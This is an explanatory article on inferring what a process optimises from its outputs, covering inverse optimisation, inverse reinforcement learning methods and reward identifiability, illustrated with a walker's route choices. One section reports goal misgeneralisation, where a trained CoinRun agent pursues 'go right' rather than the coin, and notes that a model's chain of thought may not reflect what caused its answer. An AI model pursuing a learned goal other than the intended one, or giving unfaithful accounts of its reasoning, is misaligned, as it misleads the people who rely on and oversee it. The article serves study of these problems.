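# Inferring what a process optimises from what it produces, and how such explanations go wrong

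## What does it mean to explain an outcome by the optimiser behind it?

To explain an outcome by optimisation is to name a quantity that the outcome makes large or small, and a process that searched for outcomes of that kind. An economist explains a purchase by the buyer's preferences, a biologist explains the shape of a wing by the flight it allows, and an engineer may explain a trained AI system's moves by the score it is optimising. Usually nobody can observe the quantity, so the investigator starts from the outcome, assumes that some process optimised something to produce it, and infers what that something was. Psychologists and computer scientists have built formal methods for this inference, but several answers can still fit the same facts, as they can for a casual observer.

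A woman walks to work every day by a thirty-minute route through a park, although the map shows a twenty-minute one. She may like the park. The shorter route may be closed, or she may wrongly believe it is closed because she saw a barrier there last spring and has not been back. Or she may have no present reason and take the longer route out of habit. All four explanations predict the same walk on an ordinary morning.

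Explanations of a woman's walk through the park can put the cause in different places. If she walks there because she likes the park, the cause is her objective, the quantity that an optimiser increases. If she walks there because a road is closed, the cause is a constraint, which limits her options whatever she wants. If she mistakenly believes the road is closed, the cause is an imagined constraint. If she walks there out of habit, there is no optimiser behind at least this morning's walk, because an optimiser selects among possible outcomes by how well they score on some objective, and she is not selecting.

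*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with the puzzle of a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. Its account rests on what philosophers call the principle of rationality: people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe. Someone who knows any two of the environment, the goal and the action can use this principle to work out the third. Experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, on which the paper builds, found that infants of six to twelve months already do this when they watch simple shapes move about a screen. Someone watching the woman has a harder task than the infants, because he knows her action but has to guess at the environment, her goal and her beliefs.

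### From objective to outcome, and back

Mathematicians call the ordinary direction the forward problem: given an objective and constraints, find the best decision. The inverse problem runs the other way. It takes decisions as given and looks for an objective, or constraints, or both, that would make those decisions the best available. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, write the forward problem as

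$$\min_x \{ f(x,\theta) \mid x \in X(\theta) \}$$

where $x$ is the decision, $f$ is the cost to be made small, $X$ is the set of permitted decisions, and $\theta$ stands for whatever the observer does not know. Commuters' route preferences are among the things that researchers estimate in this way.

Suppose the walker minimises her minutes on foot, less a bonus of $\theta$ minutes for going through the park. Her total is then 20 for the short route and $30 - \theta$ for the park route, so with both roads open, the park route is best whenever $\theta$ is at least 10. The forward problem has a single answer for every $\theta$ except 10, where the routes tie, but the inverse problem has a range of answers, because a bonus of 10, 15 or 60 fits a year of identical walks through the park equally well. Chan and colleagues call this range the inverse-feasible set.

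Now suppose the short road is closed, so the park route is the only one left. Every value of $\theta$ then fits her choice, including zero and the negative values of someone who dislikes parks. The observer's conclusion about her preferences therefore depends on what he assumes about the roads. If he wrongly assumes the short road is open, he will conclude that she likes parks, even though his arithmetic is correct. The same dependence arises in the best-studied class of models, those with linear costs and constraints, where researchers generally estimate either the objective or the constraints and take the other as known.

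Real behaviour is also not always optimal. If on some mornings she takes a thirty-five-minute street with no park on it, while the short road is open, no value of $\theta$ makes all her walks optimal. The usual remedy is to choose the $\theta$ under which her walks fall least short of the best, by some agreed measure. The observer then needs a view about how people fall short as well as what they want.

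Baker and colleagues compare inferring people's goals from their actions to vision, where the brain has to recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image that many scenes could have produced. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning that the data alone do not determine the answer. To infer goals, the observer also uses prior knowledge about which goals people are likely to have.

### Decisions in sequence

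A walk is a chain of choices, one at each corner, and each turn limits which turns are possible later. The standard model for such chains is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the corner where the walker stands), a set of actions (the streets she can take from there), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

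Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of a whole path as the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at $t = 3$ adds 7.29 to the return. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the agent takes an action with the highest expected return.

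The scheme applies to many activities besides walking. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transition function reflects the chance that a difficult shot goes astray, and each shot carries a penalty of 1.

A policy need not come from an optimiser. The woman who walks from habit has a policy, and even a falling stone can be described as having one. The observer sees all or part of the policy, and the four explanations are competing accounts of where it came from. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour in a Markov decision process, starts from the policy. It also needs an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest such assumption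 is that the agent acts optimally.

### Agents, selection and training

Optimisers can work in very different ways. An agent that plans compares possible outcomes before it acts. Organisms vary, and over many generations natural selection spreads the traits of those that leave more descendants, without comparing possible outcomes in advance. A training process adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps towards a better score on a set of examples or trial runs.

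Anyone inferring an optimiser from an outcome needs to know when the selection happened. If the walker is a planner, she can change her route as soon as she hears that the park will shut tomorrow. A behaviour that natural selection produced in an animal will continue in a changed environment until selection, or learning during the animal's lifetime, alters it. A trained model with fixed parameters falls between these cases. Training no longer changes it, so it responds sensibly to a new situation only if what it has already learnt carries over, or if it has itself become a planner.

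*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimiser" more narrowly, for a system that internally searches through possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is an optimiser in this sense, because the definition depends on the system's inner workings. A well-optimised product also need not be an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search that produced it was done by its designer. The wider sense is more useful when natural selection is one of the candidate optimisers, because selection has no stored objective.

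### Two objectives in one trained model

Training sometimes produces a model that plans or pursues something, and then there are two objectives to distinguish. The training objective is what the training process rewarded, and the learned goal is what the trained model itself pursues, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which roughly selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people care about other things and may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as a loose analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny.

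Experiments give stronger evidence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learnt to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards.

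The explanation that the agent learned to go right is itself an inference from behaviour. The agent might instead have been heading for the tall wall beside which the coin used to lie. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured going right. They also found that the agent pursued the coin far more often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards had not distinguished colour from shape, so even an observer who knew the training objective perfectly could not have deduced the choice from it.

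Such cases are called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper, extends the term to every kind of learning system. It also adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise incompetence could be mistaken for a different goal.

Language models are trained in more than one stage. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, among the most important techniques at this stage. In a common version, described in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026),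 the model is the policy, each token is an action, and training maximises the expected reward, a score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer.

Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is working written out in words before the final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning" systems as generating and comparing several answers there before settling on one. The model generates this text with the same parameters as the answer, and any motive the text describes is also part of the model's output. Even if the description is fluent, we need separate evidence that it reflects what caused the answer.

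### Three claims, and how each can be wrong

"The system optimises X" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the system behaves as though it pursued X. A stronger claim is that some process shaped the system because it achieved X. The strongest is that the system now represents X and acts on that representation. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a stronger one can be true when a weaker one is false. For example, training shaped the CoinRun agent because it reached coins, but when the coin is moved, the agent doesn't behave as though it wanted them.

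An as-if claim is plausible but wrong when it fits the recorded behaviour but not new behaviour. For example, "She acts as if she valued the park at ten minutes or more" is wrong if she takes the short road on the day it reopens. An as-if claim can also be impossible to refute because it fits any behaviour, and so predicts nothing. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick optimises something if the objective can be "do whatever the brick does".

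A claim about history, that a behaviour arose because of some benefit, is wrong when the benefit is real but played no part in producing the behaviour. Suppose roadworks forced the woman onto the park route in her first month, and she never went back to her old one. The trees may have made her healthier and happier, and a survey of her well-being would seem to support the claim that she takes the route for the trees, even though she started taking it because of the roadworks.

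The claim about representation fails when the behaviour does not depend on X as it should. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation: they make the result of an action less desirable and see whether the action stops. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which animals learnt to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, with no reward on offer, those with little training beyond first learning the task pressed less. A fixed reflex, which involves no representation of the outcome, would have continued as before. To run the same test on the walker, we could dig up the park, tell her, and see whether she still goes.

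The devaluation test can also mislead by making goal-directed behaviour look like habit. In human versions, volunteers press keys to earn two foods and then eat one of them until they are full. Two research groups found that most people kept pressing for the food they were supposed to no longer want, and concluded that habits had formed after a single day's practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. When they replaced food with money, so that the devalued result meant a loss, most of the 107 students they analysed behaved like people pursuing a goal. Habit-like pressing was more common among those on whom the devaluation had worked poorly. However, the team had predicted a single group of goal-directed participants and found two clusters, and its reanalysis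 of the earlier data, which supported the same conclusion, was not preregistered. Still, an observer can be too quick to attribute behaviour to habit, which is as much a hypothesis as attributing it to a goal.

People also slide from one claim to another without noticing. *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, an essay on why such explanations feel so satisfying, gives the example of its author agreeing to mentor a younger academic. He rejects the suggestions that he wanted favours, a better CV or higher standing among colleagues; he wasn't too busy when asked, and it was the sort of thing he does. He imagines a determined theorist replying that he was following a norm that had evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. That reply replaces a claim about one man's motive on one occasion with a claim about cultural history over many years. The new claim might be true, but asking him about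 his motive would not show it. The essay argues that anyone who explains something by optimisation must show that optimisation is happening. For the norm, that would mean evidence of how it spread.

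## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from behaviour?

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assume that they know the agent's options and the results of its actions, and that only the reward is unknown. For the walker, they would have a map and the walking times, but not her preferences. Later systems build on four methods from 2000 to 2008. These methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the behaviour and in whether they allow the agent to make mistakes.

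### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In their simplest case, there are finitely many states, the observer knows what the agent does in each of them, and the reward depends only on the state. The reward function is then a list of numbers, $R$, with one entry per state. Here $a_1$ is the action the agent takes, and $P_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$.

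The value of a state, $V$, is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, which means that $P_{a_1}V$ is at least as large as $P_aV$ in every entry. Substituting for $V$ produces the condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, gives as Ng and Russell's theorem:

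$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

The curved sign means that every entry on the left is at least zero. This condition is linear in $R$, so linear programming, a standard way of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can search the permitted rewards quickly.

Suppose the walker has only two places to choose from at every step, the street and the park, and she always chooses the park. The matrix condition then reduces to $R_{\text{park}} \ge R_{\text{street}}$. Rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for the street satisfy it, and so do 100 and −3.

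Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for every policy in every environment, because any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros. If an agent earns nothing whatever it does, no policy is better than any other, so all of them are optimal.

To avoid such empty answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that makes the agent's action better than the next-best one by the largest margin. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. They maximised

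$$\sum_s \Big[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \neq a_1} Q(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap, doubling every reward would double the margin, and there would be no largest one. The penalty $\lambda$ favours simple answers, in which only a few states carry any reward.

In the two-place example, with a cap of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a small penalty, this procedure gives the park a reward of 1 and the street −1. If we raise $\lambda$ above 1.8, the reward goes back to zero everywhere. The walker's behaviour determined only that the park is worth at least as much as the street. The numbers came from the cap and the penalty, which the observer chose. A wide margin is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it isn't evidence that she strongly prefers the park.

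### Doing as well as an expert without knowing the reward

Someone who wants a machine to drive well may not care which of these rewards is the driver's own. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such a person can avoid the choice altogether. They described each state by a list of $k$ features, $\phi(s)$, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. Each policy then has a vector of discounted feature totals, which they called its feature expectations:

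$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

The expected return of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

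The walker can take a 15-minute route through the park or a 10-minute route by the street, and she takes the park on 80% of days. Ignoring discounting, she averages 14 minutes and 0.8 park visits a day. Anyone who matches both averages earns the same average reward as she does under any reward that is a weighted sum of minutes and park visits, including rewards she would hate.

The algorithm reaches such a match in rounds. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy so far by the largest margin. It then solves the forward problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin is no more than $\varepsilon$. Finally, it mixes the collected policies, because for almost any fixed weights the walker's best policy is either always the park or always the street, and neither reproduces her averages.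 Choosing the park policy with 80% probability each morning, and the street policy otherwise, reproduces them.

Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recorded paths are enough. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With two features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1,753 paths. It does not include the number of states. One test, on a grid of 16,384 cells, used 64 features instead of a separate reward for each cell.

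Each round involves a guess at the expert's reward, but the guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm may never recover the reward the expert was pursuing.

### Turning choice frequencies into weights

If the walker takes the park on 80% of days, a method that assumes optimal behaviour can explain the mixture only as an exact tie. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. An observer starts with a prior, $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward is before any behaviour comes in. The likelihood says how probable the observed actions would be under each reward. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

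$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

For the likelihood, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach, the probability of an action depends on the return that the agent could expect after taking it:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on. An agent that fits this formula is Boltzmann-rational. It chooses worse options less often, but still chooses them sometimes. People who consistently err in the same direction do not fit the formula.

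With two options, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals the difference between their values, so an observer can calculate that difference directly from how often each is chosen.

Let the value of a route be $p$ if it goes through the park, less $c$ for every minute. The walker takes the 15-minute park route over the 10-minute street on 80% of days, which is odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

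$$p - 5c = 1.386$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The pairs that satisfy it form a straight line, and every pair on the line predicts the same 80%. They disagree about other choices, such as one between a 15-minute and a 25-minute route that both go through the park:

| Cost per minute, $c$ | Value of the park, $p$ | What she is like | Chance of taking the 15-minute park route over the 25-minute one |
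|---|---|---|---|
| −0.277 | 0 | Indifferent to parks, enjoys a long walk | 6% |
| 0 | 1.386 | Likes the park, indifferent to time | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.886 | Would walk 18.9 extra minutes for the park | 73% |
| 0.294 | 2.858 | Would walk 9.7 extra minutes for the park | 95% |
| 1 | 6.386 | Would walk 6.4 extra minutes for the park | over 99.9% |

("Would walk" here means the extra time at which she would be equally likely to take either route.)

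Now suppose the street closes for a month, so she has to choose between the two park routes, and she takes the shorter one on 95% of days. The odds are 19 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.944. Both routes go through the park, so $p$ cancels and $10c = 2.944$, which gives a penalty of about 0.294 per minute. Substituting this into the equation for the street gives $p = 1.386 + 5 \times 0.294$, or about 2.86. The park is therefore worth about 2.86 / 0.294, or 9.7, minutes to her.

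The closure helped because it changed the time while leaving the park in both options. Another year of choices between the same park route and street would have measured the 80% more precisely without shortening the line. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies this remedy in general and shows how behaviour in sufficiently different environments reduces the ambiguity.

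The weights 0.294 and 2.86 have no natural unit, because a walker who cared twice as much about everything but was also twice as erratic would produce the same frequencies. The figure of 9.7 minutes is more reliable because it depends only on the ratio of the weights.

A Bayesian observer would also report how sure he is. Suppose he already knows that each minute lowers the reward by 0.294, and considers it equally likely that the park is worth 0, 5 or 10 minutes. Under those three rewards, he expects her to take the park over the street on 19%, 50% and 81% of days. If she takes the park on eight of the first ten days, his probabilities become about 0.01%, 13% and 87%, and the prior has almost no influence left. However, if she only ever chooses between that park route and that street, all the weight pairs on the line have the same likelihood. No matter how many days he watches, he will think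 one pair more probable than another only if he thought so before he began.

### Comparing whole routes

A model that assigns probabilities at each junction can favour some routes over others that are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B. One path leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and divide later. If a driver chooses between equally good roads at each junction with equal probability, the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The percentages can differ on the way back. If a real driver has no preference and takes each path a third of the time, an observer who fits this model would have to explain the driver's choices by a preference that the driver doesn't have.

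Ziebart and colleagues avoided this by assigning a probability to each whole path $\zeta$ (zeta):

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ is the path's feature count, such as its total minutes and whether it crosses the park, $\theta$ is the list of reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely wherever they branch, so each of the three paths has probability 1/3.

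The formula also selects a single distribution over behaviours, whereas feature matching alone can allow many. If a walker averages 15 minutes on park routes of 10, 15 and 20 minutes, she may take the middle one every day, or alternate between the short and the long. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the observed averages allow, which here gives each route a third. That is the most cautious guess for someone who knows only the average, but it is a poor description of a woman who takes the 15-minute route every day. With minutes as its only feature, the model cannot represent a preference for the middle route, and fitting it to her walks would imply that she is indifferent to time.

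To fit the weights, an observer makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction in which to adjust them, the gradient of the log-likelihood $L$, has a simple form:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average feature count in the data, and the second is the average the model predicts under its current weights. If people's routes contain more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes up.

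To run one step of this for the walker, we start with both weights at zero, so the model gives each available route a probability of one half. When she chooses between the street and the park, she averages 14 minutes and 0.8 park visits, but the model predicts 12.5 and 0.5. On those days alone, the gradient is +1.5 for minutes and +0.3 for the park, as though she might enjoy longer walks. When she chooses between the two park routes, she averages 15.5 minutes against a predicted 20, so the gradient for minutes is −4.5. Both routes cross the park, so the gradient for the park is zero. With equal numbers of days of each kind, the gradients add up to −3.0 for minutes and +0.3 for the park. The first step therefore makes the weight on minutes negative and the weight on the park positive. The fit stops at −0.294 per minute and 2.86 for the park, where the observed and predicted averages agree.

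When each action has only one possible result, as turning into a street does, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so small steps up the gradient lead to the best fit. A city has too many possible paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards to calculate the expected number of times a driver uses each road. For environments with random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues needed a simplifying assumption to keep the calculation manageable.

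They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the corner-by-corner model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. The improvements were statistically significant, but the fastest-route rule already achieved most of the accuracy.

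Once the weights are known, the model can also infer where a driver is going. When Ziebart and colleagues applied Bayes' theorem to a half-finished trip heading west, destinations to the east became very improbable, because starting west would be a very inefficient way to reach them. The weights describe 25 drivers taken together, so an accurate prediction does not show that any one driver makes the trade-offs the weights represent.

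### What a recovered reward is for

Engineers often want a reward so that they can imitate an expert, and the reward they infer need not be the expert's own. If a policy trained on the inferred reward matches the expert's feature expectations, Abbeel and Ng's bound guarantees that its return under the true reward is similar to the expert's, provided that the true reward depends on the chosen features.

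They may also want the reward to carry over to new settings. A driver's exact steering movements do not help on a road with different traffic, but weights on safe distances and speed still apply. Transfer requires more of a reward than imitation does. Suppose the council opens a 20-minute park path beside the 10-minute street. With the fitted weights, the walker would take the path on about 48% of days. With $c = 0$ she would take it on 80% of days, and with $c = 1$ on under 3%. Both of those values also fit her original choice between the park and the street. For transfer, a reward only needs to rank the new options well, even if it misdescribes the person who supplied the demonstrations. The engineer can test the trained system in the new setting and judge the results.

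Biologists and psychologists may want to know the reward itself. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) give the foraging of bees and the singing of birds as examples, and Ng and Russell had already proposed using IRL to find the reward that a natural system optimises. For this purpose, a false reward is a failure even if it predicts every recorded action, because the investigator is claiming to know what the agent is pursuing. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitation, where the inferred preferences only have to help copy the behaviour, from understanding, where they have to capture the agent's real intentions as faithfully as possible.

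### Rewards written as code

Many recent IRL methods represent the reward as a neural network. This may train an agent well, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the network. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward function as a short Python program that people can read. The program takes a description of the state and returns a number.

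The process begins with recordings of an expert and recordings of random behaviour, from which the language model writes a first set of candidate programs. The system scores each candidate $r$ by how well it separates expert states, $S_e$, from the rest, $S_n$:

$$f(r) = E_{s \sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + E_{s \sim S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D_r(s)$ acts as an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learning agent would take the action. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The language model receives a parent's code and examples that the code scored badly, then rewrites the code. The best of the old and new programs survive, and the process repeats for up to 100 generations. In some experiments the researchers also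 trained an agent on the best reward, added the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, and searched again.

In one set of tests, Sapora and colleagues ran GRACE on BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The expert was a program that solves the levels optimally. From eight of its demonstrations per task, GRACE found rewards that scored the expert's successful states above all others, including in recordings that the search had not used. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on these rewards. For comparison, they trained some agents on the true reward and others with GAIL, an older method in which a neural network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. They gave GAIL 2,000 demonstrations per task.

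| Share of attempts that succeeded | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE needed far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, but its programs could read each cell's contents from a table, while GAIL's network had to interpret pictures. The levels marked as new are the best test of whether the system infers goals or reproduces memorised ones. Sapora and colleagues designed them because the language model's training data might have included public code for the standard levels. On two of the new levels, even agents given the true reward mostly failed, so we can learn little about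 GRACE from the success rates there. On the third, GRACE's agents succeeded less than half as often as agents given the true reward.

GRACE was also tested on simulated robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward, agents trained on GRACE's rewards averaged a score of 2,143, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward. One of the published Hopper programs gives a bonus when certain numbers in the robot's state are negative, with the comment that "expert states are typically negative". This bonus describes a statistical difference between the expert's states and the learner's, which can be enough to train an agent even though it doesn't explain what the robot is meant to do.

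When a recovered reward is written as readable code, people can easily spot where it may differ from what the user wanted. GRACE's program for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits, and 100 when the digits match the request, whether or not the timer is running. A reader can see that last condition and consider whether the user wanted the timer started.

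In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. Such a reward can still separate the expert's recordings from the failures perfectly if none of the failures show the agent opening the right doors in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues report that adding such a failure easily corrects the mistake, but someone first has to know that the order matters.

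## How many objectives fit the same behaviour?

When the walker's reward had only two weights, one for minutes and one for the park, a single street closure was enough to show how many minutes the park was worth to her. Reward functions usually have far more unknowns. In a town with ten places and four actions available in each, a reward for every combination of place, action and next place is a list of 400 numbers. The walker's policy, which fully describes her behaviour, gives the probability of each action in each place. The four probabilities in each place add up to 1, so only three are independent, and an observer who knows her policy exactly has just 30 independent numbers from which to infer the 400.

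An objective is partially identifiable when the data narrow it to a set of candidates but cannot single one out. Skalse and Abate describe this set by finding every change to a reward that does not alter the behaviour. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows the transition function and the discount factor, and that the agent behaves exactly as the observer's model of its behaviour describes. Any remaining ambiguity is therefore not due to a small sample or a wrong theory of the agent.

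### Changes that leave behaviour alone

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. An optimal agent behaves as before, because the best action stays the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent becomes more decisive. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, she chooses it 73% of the time, and doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. The observer can use this difference only if he already knows how erratic she is.

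Rewards can also move between the possible results of one action. Suppose a bench in the park is free on half of all days, whatever the walker does. A reward of 1 for every visit has the same average as a reward of 2 when the bench is free and 0 when it is taken, so she has the same reason to go. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state. It covers every pair of rewards for which

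$$E[R_1(s,a,S')] = E[R_2(s,a,S')]$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. Results that never happen do not affect the average. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out, the rewards for impossible transitions can therefore be anything at all.

The third change, potential shaping, moves reward through time. We attach a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and alter the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$:

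$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the walker goes from home to a café and then to her office, where she stays and gets no further reward. The first step has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. We assign a potential of 5 to the café and a potential of 0 to both home and the office.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
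| Home to café | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Café to office | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return for the whole walk | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

If we read these rewards as motives, the original describes a woman who wants to get to work and doesn't care about the café, while the shaped reward describes one who loves the café and hates going on to the office. If we add a direct street from home to the office with a reward of 0.5, shaping doesn't change that reward, because both ends have a potential of 0. The café route is better by 0.4 under either reward, so an optimal walker always takes it and a Boltzmann-rational one takes it on 60% of days.

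The trick works on paths of any length because the walker receives each place's potential when she arrives and gives it back when she leaves, with the factor $\gamma$ correcting for the delay between the two. Only the potential of her starting place remains, and that is the same for every path from there. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, as long as the process never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step is the same as giving every state a potential of −10.

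Suppose she can end the walk at the café, with nothing to gain or lose afterwards. Under the original reward, stopping there gives a return of 0 and going on gives 0.9, so she goes on. Under the shaped reward, stopping gives 4.5 and going on still gives 0.9, so she stops. The two rewards fitted the same behaviour only while she always left the café, because leaving cancelled the potential she gained on arriving.

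This is consistent with the theorem Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities, because the theorem applies when shaping continues after she stops. If "stopping" means sitting in the café for ever, shaping also changes the reward for each step of sitting there, by 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The discounted total of those steps is −5, so her return from home is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, and the two rewards agree again. Someone who infers a reward from complete journeys and then uses it in a task that can stop halfway may get very different behaviour from what he observed.

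### Perfect agents reveal less

An optimal agent's behaviour shows only which actions are best, so it allows many further changes to the reward. Skalse and Abate describe them all at once. Choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, and then any rewards that satisfy

$$E[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\psi(S')] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before, and for no others. For example, let home be worth 7, the café 20 and the office 0. The step from the café to the office then needs a reward of 20, and the step from home to the café needs 7 − 0.9 × 20 = −11. The direct street can have any reward below 7. A walker with rewards of −11, 20 and 6 takes the café route every day, as does a walker with −11, 20 and −1,000, and as did the original one with 0, 1 and 0.5.

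If these walkers are Boltzmann-rational, we can tell them apart by how often they lapse. The original walker takes the café route on 60% of days, the one with 6 for the direct street takes the café route on 73%, and the one with −1,000 almost never goes direct.

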